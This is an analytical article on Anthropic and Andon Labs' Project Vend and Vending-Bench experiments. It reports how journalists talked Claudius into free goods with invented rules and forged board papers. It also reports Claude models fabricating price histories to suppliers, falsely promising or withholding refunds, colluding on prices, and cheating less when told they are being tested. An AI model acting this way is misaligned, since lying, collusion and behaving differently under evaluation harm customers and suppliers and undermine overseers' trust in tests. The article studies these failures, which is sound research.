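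When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, the copies ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual part began.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a range of models for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, starting them with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The system card describes spiritual bliss as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. This is also a fair description of the shop's log. The table combines these results with the 2025 finding for Opus 4.

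| Model | Known role in Project Vend | What happened when two copies talked freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | Most conversations reached cosmic or spiritual themes by 30 turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Phase two | Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 32 per cent ended in spiritual bliss |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Later part of phase two | None ended in spiritual bliss |
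| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Probably the 2026 shop | 66 per cent ended in exchanges of single emojis |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 57 per cent ended in exchanges of single emojis |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 55 per cent ended in circular talk about being unable to finish |

Spiritual bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation, but the newer models still had trouble ending a conversation. Copies of Mythos Preview repeatedly said their next message would be the last, then sent another. Some pairs started with a small task they had made up, such as writing a sonnet together, and dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic concludes that all the models lack direction without a goal from outside the conversation.

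### Why would two agents drift together?

Petersson told Latent Space that he didn't know, but offered the hypothesis that the agents revert to being helpful assistants. This hypothesis depends on what fills the context window. While an agent deals with customers and suppliers, most of the text in its context window comes from outside. When two agents talk to each other for hours, their own messages gradually replace that text. Each agent then responds mainly to what a copy of itself wrote, and both return to the habits they share.

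In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss a related mechanism, in which a small bias in the way a model converses grows over many turns. If, as a hypothetical example, each reply were 5 per cent more enthusiastic than the message before it, enthusiasm would increase more than elevenfold after 50 replies. A customer's question about a product would interrupt this growth, but another copy of the same model adds to it because it shares the bias.

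Petersson's hypothesis explains the CEO's leniency well. Seymour Cash started out strict but became kind after discussing each case with an agent inclined to be kind. The hypothesis explains the agents' talk of transcendence less well, because helpful assistants don't normally talk about eternity. The habit they amplified in each other may have been narrower, such as agreeing warmly with the last message. Each agent would then have had to outdo the other's praise, and would soon have run out of business language strong enough to do so.

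Anthropic reports that "more aggressive prompting" eventually dealt with the CEO's habit of rambling about spiritual matters all night. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, because firmer wording should have made little difference if the models always returned to their underlying character whatever the prompt said. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version, in which the agents have a tendency that grows when they read little except each other's messages, and a firm instruction can hold it back because the program repeats that instruction at every step.

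But the new model, rather than the firmer prompts, may have ended the all-night conversations. Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 during phase two, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in automated tests the new model showed fewer spiritual behaviours, such as unprompted prayers, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos, than its predecessors. It was also less emotional in general, which Anthropic says it had not fully intended. Anthropic does not say when it introduced the firmer prompts or when the conversations stopped. If they stopped while Sonnet 4 was still running the shop, the prompts deserve most of the credit, but if they stopped only after the switch, the new model might have ended them even under the old prompts.

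Anthropic's staff credit the prompts, and they could see the order in which things happened, so their explanation deserves some weight. It would also be easy to test directly. Two Sonnet 4 agents could continue one of the saved conversations, once with the old prompts and once with the new ones, and two Sonnet 4.5 agents could do the same.

The free conversations also suggest a simpler remedy than a firmer character, because copies of Opus 4 that could stop usually did so before the trouble started. Claudius had to report to its boss, and no published account mentions a rule about when a discussion was over. A limit on the number of messages, or an instruction to stop once nobody had new business to raise, might have prevented most of those overnight exchanges. Either would probably help newer models too, since two copies of Sonnet 4.6 with nothing to do tend to exchange single emojis instead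 of mantras, which also wastes money.

### A separate job for Clothius

Clothius, the merchandise agent, worked out better than the CEO. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs created it because custom merchandise was among the most common requests at the time. It had its own tools for putting a customer's image on an object and ordering the result. Most of its products were clothes, but the most popular was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Based on Anthropic's product chart, The Decoder puts the ball's profit margin at more than 40 per cent.

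Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate. Claudius could leave the T-shirts to Clothius and concentrate on food and drink. But Seymour Cash made many of the same decisions as Claudius, such as whether to give a customer a discount, using the same model and often the same information. A speaker in the video transcribed in Learning Library similarly says that having Claude as both CEO and store manager "was just too similar".

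The comparison is a little unfair to the CEO. Anthropic could count the profits from Clothius's products, while a manager's contribution is spread over everything the shop sells. Custom goods may also be easier to sell at a profit, because customers can't compare their prices with a supermarket's. And a separate role did not prevent pricing mistakes, such as the one with the shop's own branded hats.

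Still, Clothius presumably ran on Claude as well, so a better model is unlikely to explain its success. It had work that no other agent was doing, and customers could see whether a design was what they had asked for. Seymour Cash, by contrast, mainly gave approvals, and Claudius would not object to getting too many.

### Working together in 2026

In the founders' interview with Latent Space, Backlund said that putting a CEO over Claudius had not worked with earlier models but was going better with the latest Sonnet. By then, Seymour Cash ran new projects, such as a mystery box it had proposed selling, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius also had less need for a strict boss because its pricing had improved.

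Backlund spoke of the all-night conversations in the past tense. The newer model may have helped, and so may the division of labour, since two agents with different projects have less reason to discuss the same one for hours. Petersson also thinks that newer models behave less like assistants because they are trained with more reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as completing a task. On his own hypothesis, two such models would have less of an assistant's character to fall back on. Neither founder gave figures for 2026, and Backlund admitted that Andon Labs had explored different arrangements of agents "almost too little".

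Claudius completed the Amazon purchase before reading Seymour Cash's order to stop. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two processes acts first.

The standard solution in ordinary software is to make each process claim a task before starting it. The agents could share a list of purchases, and the checkout tool could block checkout for any item that another agent had claimed. A Slack message does not block the other agent, which can carry on until it next reads the channel.

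Seymour Cash treated the purchase as disobedience. It told Claudius they would have to talk about its job, and Petersson said he and his colleagues half expected it to fire Claudius. Seymour Cash also counted two earlier failures to follow orders against Claudius, but Backlund did not describe them. If Claudius had read those orders and ignored them, the failures were coherence lapses of the kind Seymour Cash was there to prevent. If it had missed the orders in the same way, Seymour Cash was blaming Claudius for a fault in the messaging system.

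## What happened when reporters tested the old and new versions in one newsroom?

Claudius and Seymour Cash also worked outside Anthropic, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists were free to trick them. The newsroom tried the phase-one set-up and then the phase-two set-up over about three weeks in late 2025. This is the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison, because many of the same people used both in the same office. Both versions ended up giving everything away, though the second held out for a time and at first recognised a forgery.

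Anthropic arranged the trial because its employees had slowed their attempts to trick Claudius, and it wanted to test the agent in a hostile setting outside its control. According to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the reporter Joanna Stern agreed to take part in mid-November. Andon Labs supplied a cabinet with a fridge bolted to the side and a touch screen where customers paid by card or phone. The machine had no locks or sensors, so Claudius depended on customers' honesty and on Stern, who stocked the machine and logged its contents. Claudius started with $1,000.

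### The first version gives in

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the first version without a supervisor, and a human had to approve its purchases. While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, Claudius was strict. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", turned down a request for cigarettes and had doubts about selling underwear.

Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages, it announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours on a Monday when everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

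During this period Claudius also agreed to buy several bottles of wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline mentions a loss of only hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

Buying the PlayStation is the first version's clearest coherence lapse, since Claudius had ruled out buying one under any circumstances. The loss is a less reliable measure of its judgement. Stern writes that she had to approve purchases, so the console could reach the newsroom only if she approved the order.

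It is less clear that Claudius lost track of what it was. Stern writes that Long got it to "embrace its communist roots", but it doesn't call itself a Soviet machine in any of the messages she quotes. It signed the announcement of the free-for-all as Claudius and presented the event as research into market behaviour. Its lengthy argument with Long does resemble the conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw other models drift away from the assistant's character, because the argument kept returning to what Claudius was.

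### The cash beside the machine

One morning, Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash. Claudius had told the colleague that it had left the money there for her.

Claudius could not have left cash beside the machine, because it had no body and, since customers paid by card or phone, no banknotes. Taken literally, the remark was both a fabrication and an identity claim, like the promise to deliver snacks in a blazer. In both cases, Claudius described a physical act at a particular place, which a customer could check by walking over.

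The newsroom remark is weaker evidence than the blazer messages. Stern paraphrases it, so Claudius may have meant that a person had left the money on its behalf. She also doesn't report that Claudius defended the claim or called itself human.

Stern gives no date for the incident, but she describes it at the end of her account of the first version, which suggests that the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If so, the same model made a similar claim in a different office more than seven months after the blazer episode, with no known quarrel with Andon Labs beforehand. That would make a cause specific to Anthropic's office on 31 March less likely. The model and its role as a shop owner would be more likely causes, since both were present each time.

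### The second version and the forged board papers

After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as supervisor. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 without approval. Seymour Cash reported that it had stopped the free promotion and would monitor revenue. Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests, but Stern does not say how many days this lasted.

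Long then produced forged company documents. According to one, the business existed partly to bring fun to the newspaper's employees. Another appeared to record a board meeting that suspended Seymour Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales.

Claudius reacted well at first, telling Seymour Cash that the notes appeared "to be fabricated" and describing them as an attempt at fraud. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to accept any instructions based on them until one of four named colleagues confirmed the meeting. The two agents kept discussing the matter, Seymour Cash eventually accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again. Stern does not say whether any of the four confirmed the meeting.

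Seymour Cash's check was weaker than it looked because it demanded confirmation from an "actual board member", apparently accepting that the shop had a board and that journalists sat on it. One of the four was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had already talked the first version into charging nothing. Andon Labs, which had set up the business, would have been a better source. Anthropic's published phase-one prompt told Claudius that it could ask Andon Labs questions for free, but nobody has published the instructions for the second version.

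This was a coherence lapse as well as a bad decision, because the agents acted on documents that Claudius had correctly identified as suspicious. They had the relevant information, since Claudius had put its warning in writing. The related agent Vendo rejected a forged letter in 2026, but the newsroom case shows that an agent can spot a forgery and still act on it later.

Stern reports no identity claim that clearly came from the second version. When Andon Labs shut the machine down, Claudius told the newsroom that its biggest dream was to prove that "a digital agent" could build something meaningful with humans. The phase-one prompt used the same phrase to describe Claudius. Sonnet 4.5 was presumably running the shop by then, so the newer version could probably still describe itself correctly after losing control of its prices, though one farewell message doesn't show that it always could.

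### How fair was the comparison?

The trial changed several things at once, and some of them made the second version's job harder. Nobody tested the changes separately, so the effects in this table are inferences.

| Difference in the second version | Likely effect on its results |
|---|---|
| Newer model | May have helped Claudius to recognise the forgery |
| Supervisor agent | Restored prices, then accepted the forged decision |
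| Revised instructions and tools | Probably improved research and pricing, with no known procedure for checking documents |
| Orders of up to $80 without approval | Gave it more freedom to make small mistakes |
| Reporters with a week's practice | Made manipulation more likely to succeed |
| A shop already giving goods away | Left it to repair the first version's decisions |

The reporters' practice matters most for judging the newer model. Everyone tried the old version first, so Long already knew how Claudius responded to pressure when she tested the new one. Even if the two versions were equally easy to fool, the second might have given in sooner because of that practice. Boredom could have had the opposite effect, as it did among Anthropic's staff. Testing the newer version first in a second newsroom would have helped to separate these effects from those of the version change.

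Neither company says whether Andon Labs cleared Claudius's notes or restored the $1,000 balance before the second version started. Seymour Cash's message about ending the promotion shows that the second version took over a shop with free goods. If Claudius also kept its old notes, Sonnet 4.5 may have read records of earlier giveaways as examples of normal business.

The newsroom's second version also differed somewhat from the one in Anthropic's offices. At Anthropic, a human took part in every phase-two purchase, while the newsroom's version needed no approval for small orders. The newsroom result therefore doesn't establish how Claudius would have behaved at Anthropic under the same pressure.

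The two versions can't be compared by their losses either, because Stern gives no separate loss for the second. A total would reflect both the agents' decisions and how many snacks people took while everything was free.

Many of the customers were also trying to make the shop fail. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied on frontpage, a reader called ttcbj objected that news outlets kept trying to break the agent. ttcbj wanted Anthropic to give it to someone who would try to make it work, since most customers have no interest in ruining a business they rely on. This is a good reason to treat the trial as a test of resistance to manipulation rather than a forecast of ordinary trading. Anthropic itself says it has made most of its progress in dealings with customers who act in good faith.

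In *Prepare for That Stupid World*, Ploum (2025) calls the story "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic, with the message that AI is funny but needs improving. Anthropic did propose the trial, and Logan Graham of Anthropic praised the reporters' skill at breaking the system. But Stern called the result "a complete disaster", which would be unusual in an advertisement. A more serious limitation is that a short, funny article will naturally feature the most spectacular failures. This one gives no count of routine orders that went well, or of small false statements that weren't funny.

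### Did the context window fill up?

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of its goals and rules.

Andon Labs' simulation, *Vending-Bench*, gives this explanation some support. Backlund and Petersson (2025) limited how much recent text OpenAI's GPT-4o mini could see to 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger limits performed worse, so more history can hurt performance even when a model has room for it.

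But Backlund and Petersson concluded that longer inputs could not be the only reason for the decline. They compared the day each of nine models filled its 30,000-token context window with the day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped before theirs had filled.

They also reported a correlation of only 0.167 between the two dates, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, without which the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not show that full windows cause breakdowns. A model that does little on each simulated day takes more days to fill its window, and may also take more days to reach whatever makes it fail. The 51 days of continued sales are better evidence.

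The explanation fits the first version in the newsroom fairly well. Claudius was strict when its history was short and gave in after a great many messages. But by then more people were trying to fool it, and they had tried more arguments. A shorter history containing only the most persuasive messages might have had the same effect.

The explanation fits the second version less well. When Claudius warned Seymour Cash about the forged notes, it could still recognise a fraud and connect it with the CEO's authority. It gave up that judgement during the discussion that followed. The window could have filled up in the meantime, but Backlund's description of the pair to Latent Space suggests a simpler reason, which is that their views converged as they talked. Neither company has published the most direct evidence, which would be how full the window was at either moment.

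### Fewer guardrails, and worse models before

Graham also told The Wall Street Journal that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic provides to Claude's users. Anthropic partly supports this in a footnote, saying that it added no new sophisticated guardrails or classifiers against jailbreaks in either phase. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its rules, and a classifier here is a separate program that screens messages for such attempts. Anthropic does not say there which of the usual protections, if any, it had removed.

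Missing guardrails could help explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes, but they are a less convincing explanation for the free snacks. There is no obvious reason a filter against dangerous content would block a price of zero. A shop would need a different safeguard, such as a minimum price that the agent cannot change. Anthropic added no such guardrails in either phase, so their absence also does little to explain any difference between the two versions.

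Graham said that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos represented enormous progress. The trial could not test the first claim because it included no model older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its best evidence of progress is that the second version questioned the forged notes, while the first complied with Barry's invented rule. But these were different deceptions, and Stern does not say whether the first version raised doubts before complying.

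A reader called Tarsul took the opposite view in the discussion copied on frontpage, writing that ChatGPT with a custom prompt would have produced basically the same result in December 2022, but conceding that the newer system had probably taken more back and forth to break. The amount of persuasion reporters needed would be a better measure of progress than whether they eventually succeeded, since a patient group may defeat either version. Stern reports that the first version announced its free-for-all after more than 140 messages, but gives no comparable count for the second.

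## What do simulations show when only the model changes?

Logan Graham's claim that older models would have done far worse is easier to examine in a simulation, where Andon Labs can change only the model. Vending-Bench, the firm's simulated vending business, came before Claudius and supplied most of the shop's code. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the simulated business well in some runs and broke down in others. Newer Claude models keep it going for a full simulated year, but several have lied to suppliers, avoided refunds or fixed prices with competitors.

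### How the first version worked

In Backlund and Petersson's published version, the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 for a machine with 12 slots. It finds products and wholesalers through a search tool and orders by email. A second agent plays a human helper who stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Each tool use advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

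The suppliers and customers are simulated too. When the agent writes to a wholesaler that exists, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about the real firm from the web. The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, the usual sales at that price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Without the adjustments for weather, season, variety and chance, the calculation is roughly:

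sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

In an invented example, a drink costs the agent $1 and usually sells 10 cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10 per cent to $2.20 cuts sales to 8.5 cans a day but increases profit from $10.00 to $10.20. The agent doesn't see these numbers and has to learn from its sales.

The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has three places to keep notes: a scratchpad for free text, a store that files facts under labels, and a database it can search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day and never read one back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped it reason.

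Each model had five runs, and each run was scored by final net worth: cash plus the purchase price of unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, ahead of $906.86 for OpenAI's o3-mini and $844.05 for a person who tried the task once, for five hours. In its best run, it tracked stock and average sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. But its net worth did not grow in two of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing.

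All five runs used the same model, instructions and tools, so chance alone could determine whether the model ran the business well or very badly. Phase one of Project Vend was a single run, so a repeat with the same model and tools might have gone much better or much worse.

### How Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to email the FBI

The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted about 18 simulated days and began to go wrong when Claude assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. Suppliers confirmed an expected arrival date, and models often assumed the goods had arrived by that morning, although they could come later in the day. Claude told its helper to stock products that were not there yet, and the helper reported errors. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

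Claude also mistakenly thought it would fail after ten days without sales. The actual limit was ten days without paying the fee, and it still had more than $470. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to a nonexistent executive team and then announced that the business had closed.

The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. Claude first complained of unauthorised charges, then addressed an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Whenever an agent replies without using a tool, the program prompts it to continue its mission. Claude refused, saying the business was dead and the FBI now held its assets. Its later replies imitated entries in a crime database and a notice from the laws of physics, and one only described its own silence.

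One of these replies listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still at risk. The lowest final net worth in any Claude 3.5 Sonnet run was also $476, so the breakdown probably cost the shop $24 in fees, plus whatever it could have earned by trading.

Claude's belief that the business had closed was a coherence lapse, because the account still showed the fee being charged. Claude also made up the transfer of assets to the FBI. It defended one false belief by inventing others, as Claudius later did in the blazer episode, but Claude doesn't claim to be human in the published messages.

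Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, reacted to a similar mistake by threatening the supplier. It checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier daily, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second, and by the end was demanding $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order.

The FBI email came from a different model, in a simulation that Anthropic describes as the step before the real shop, although news reports, including the one by CBS News, have placed it in Anthropic's office. The email never reached the FBI, and Petersson said the simulation gave the FBI no way to reply. When a host on Latent Space assumed that Vending-Bench was the shop at Anthropic, Petersson explained that there were two versions. The trading name Vendings and Stuff may add to the confusion, since both Claudius's business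 and the simulation's second version use it.

### Did a full memory cause the breakdowns?

The 2025 paper found no clear link between full context windows and the models' crashes, although Backlund later attributed the crashes to very full windows. The paper is the better evidence because it rests on measurements. The models it tested could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so a 30,000-token window used at most about a third of their capacity. GPT-4o mini's performance declined even with a 10,000-token limit.

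The FBI run probably went wrong well before its context window was full. Across its runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged roughly 15 messages per simulated day and took an average of 51 days to fill its window, or about 750 messages. In the FBI run, it was already searching for emergency contacts at message 190. The 750 figure is a rough estimate, since long emails fill a window faster than short ones.

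One of the podcast's hosts suggested that repetition was part of the cause. The agent kept trying to quit, and each new $2 charge added another contradiction to the text it was reading. This fits the run better than a full context window does, and it would explain why the replies became stranger when nothing new had happened. Backlund may still be partly right, since a longer history could make mistakes more likely even if it doesn't determine which day an agent collapses.

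### One set-up for every model

Andon Labs has since replaced the simulation with a harder one. According to the firm's page on the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs the business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge it, send something other than what they offered, deliver late or go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and a year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. An unsigned summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, puts the context limit at 69,000 tokens, after which the program trims the text.

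The prompt introduces the agent as Charles Paxton, "an autonomous AI agent". This is much clearer than Claudius's phase-one prompt, which mentioned only in passing that Claudius was an AI. So if a simulated agent never claimed to be human, that would be weak evidence of how the same model would have behaved with Claudius's original prompt.

Every model gets the same prompt, tools and simple loop, with no supervisor or other additions. If Andon Labs improved the inventory tool each time it tested a new model, a higher score could come from the tool or the model. With the setup fixed, a difference between two models' scores must come from the models or from chance, and averaging several runs reduces the part due to chance.

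The founders admitted to Latent Space that a fixed prompt could still favour one model for reasons people don't understand. As a possible example, one of the hosts said that some users thought Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6, while others said it only needed different prompts. The simulation measures how well a model does with tools that nobody has adapted to it, whereas a business would normally adapt them.

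Backlund said earlier models "crashed out earlier" and models now "survive the full year all the time". If so, long collapses like the one in the FBI run have become rare or disappeared. But the early crashes happened in the first version of the simulation, and the second has better notes, reminders and instructions. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second version would show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

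### The scores of successive Claude models

The best Claude result in Vending-Bench 2 is about 22 times the starting balance, but scores have not risen with every release. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that model's result as a step back. Most of the figures below come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The newest is from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about an Andon Labs post. The table lists the Opus models first and then the Fable models, a separate Claude line.

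| Claude model | Average balance after a year | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 | Andon Labs, leaderboard |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | Andon Labs, leaderboard |
| Opus 4.8 | A step back | Andon Labs, May 2026 |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | Andon Labs, leaderboard |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
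| Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元, November 2026 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the margin of error on either score. Each average also comes from only five runs according to the leaderboard, or six according to the September post. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $2,218 in the first version of the benchmark can't be compared with these scores, because those runs were shorter and unsold stock counted towards the score.

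The table also doesn't include any model known to have run Claudius's shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs used Sonnet models there, and no Sonnet appears in the leaderboard's top ten. The scores show how Claude models in general have developed, but not how much Claudius gained from the change to Sonnet 4.5.

The balance is also a weaker measure of coherence once every model survives the year. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, which is a sign of coherence, and buy at good prices, which depends on bargaining. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents another simulation of vending businesses, points out more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Fable 5.1's average score could reflect forgotten orders, timid bargaining or honest dealing with suppliers, and the average doesn't show which.

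### From confusion to deception

Many of the failures Andon Labs now describes depend on the agent having the facts. In its September post, the firm counts a model's false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window when the model made the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Recalling a price incorrectly by accident doesn't count. Andon Labs had found lies and mistakes hard to tell apart in its 2025 safety report on real vending machines, but the model's written reasoning makes this easier.

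Opus 5.5 met this definition when its distributor closed and it needed a new one. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the old distributor's prices. It also said the arrangement had lasted for months, when it had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and had asked its own supplier for $1.00 without success. The competing supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter.

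The price history was made up, like Claudius's conversation with Sarah, but it served a purpose and the model had the true figures available. Better notes would not have prevented the fabrication and might even have made it easier, since the agent needed the real prices to work out believable false ones.

Models can also save money dishonestly by withholding refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 avoided refunds and coordinated prices. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that Opus 4.6 falsely promised customers refunds. Opus 5 made no such promises, but it ignored complaints from customers who deserved refunds.

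Models make price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, where several of them run vending machines at the same location, can email and trade with each other, and are scored separately. Andon Labs described one such contest in a July 2026 post about Opus 5. According to Сизов's (2026) retelling, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a busy tourist street. The models wrote to each other under human names and knew that their rivals were models, but not which ones.

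All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the price cut, because it was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. Management answered every report with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

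According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also began selling wholesale without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. An agent that had lost track of its stock and suppliers probably could not have run this scheme.

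TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Opus 5's record $11,182 to a year of competitive trading. But the leaderboard lists that figure for the version in which each model runs its shop alone, so agreements with rivals cannot explain it. Lying to suppliers could explain it, because models can do that in both versions.

Newer models have not become steadily more honest or more deceptive. Andon Labs found deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but none in Opus 4.8, which also joined fewer price agreements. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, with a habit of justifying its misconduct. Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and rejected it each time, though it still lied to suppliers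 and refused refunds. Its two rivals were different models and didn't collude either, but that doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 rejected collusion in its own reasoning.

The instructions probably encourage some of this behaviour, because they tell the agent it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and a lie that lowers a supplier's price doesn't conflict with that goal. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs published its findings five days later. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's audits covered different situations. A model that seldom deceives in most conversations may do so more often when profit is its only measure of success.

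### What a simulated year leaves out

When asked how people differ from the simulation, Backlund said, "Humans are just out of distribution", meaning that they do things unlike anything in the simulation. One of the podcast's hosts added that this applied especially to Anthropic employees trying to test Claude. The first version modeled customers with a formula, so they could not pose as influencers or ask for a Cybertruck. In the second version, customers can complain and demand refunds, and suppliers may try to cheat the agent, so the simulation tests some resistance to dishonesty. But it doesn't include long arguments about the agent's identity, such as 140 messages about whether it is a Soviet vending machine.

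A simulated agent also works through a single inbox, without the ten Slack threads or hundred simultaneous orders that overwhelmed Vendo, and no customer can walk over to the machine and find nobody there. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can run a shop for a long time, but weak evidence that it would keep accurate records or describe itself correctly when dealing with mischievous colleagues.

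Recent models may also recognise the simulation. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised that it was taking a test and accurately recalled the paper about it, including each product's elasticity, reference price and usual sales. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it correctly suspected that someone had staged the event. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary. Its memory was also weak, and Andon Labs thought that caution explained only part of the low score.

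Recognising a test can change a model's honesty as well as its caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an extra line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

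Anthropic's own audits suggest that models' suspicion of being tested is a growing problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs of treating the situation as a test, in ways that affected a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic looked for these signs in the models' internal activity, so it could detect suspicion that a model didn't mention. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse.

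A model that suspects Vending-Bench is a test may behave more honestly than it would with real suppliers, or it may lie more freely because it thinks nobody will lose money. According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Misconduct in a simulation could therefore carry over to a real shop, even if the model had treated the simulation as a game.

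Andon Labs could measure the effect of a line like peralice's by adding it to half of a model's runs. A simulated year with Opus 5.5 cost $476 in September 2026, so six runs with the line and six without would cost about $5,700.

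## Does the newer model or the added tooling deserve the credit?

The tooling is the more likely cause of the better pricing in 2025, and a newer model probably explains some of the further improvement in 2026. Neither had made Claudius much harder to fool by the end of 2025. Nobody can say whether the tooling or a newer model stopped Claudius from claiming to be human, or whether anything did.

To separate the effects of the newer model and the added tooling, a researcher would run the shop with the older and newer models, each with and without the added tooling, and count the lapses in each of the four combinations. Project Vend has a good record of only two of them.

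| | Phase-one tooling | Improved tooling |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | Anthropic's shop in March and April 2025; first newsroom version | Uncertain: perhaps a few weeks in spring or early summer 2025 |
| **Sonnet 4 or later** | Uncertain: perhaps a few weeks from 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's shop in phase two and in 2026; second newsroom version |

Suppose, with invented figures, that Claudius made 20 sales a month below cost in phase one and four a month in phase two. The drop of 16 has three parts:

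total change = effect of tooling alone + effect of model alone + interaction

The interaction is any combined effect of the two changes beyond the sum of their separate effects. If the old model would have made six such sales with the new tools, and the new model 18 with the old tools, then the tooling would account for 14 of the drop of 16 and the model for two, with no interaction.

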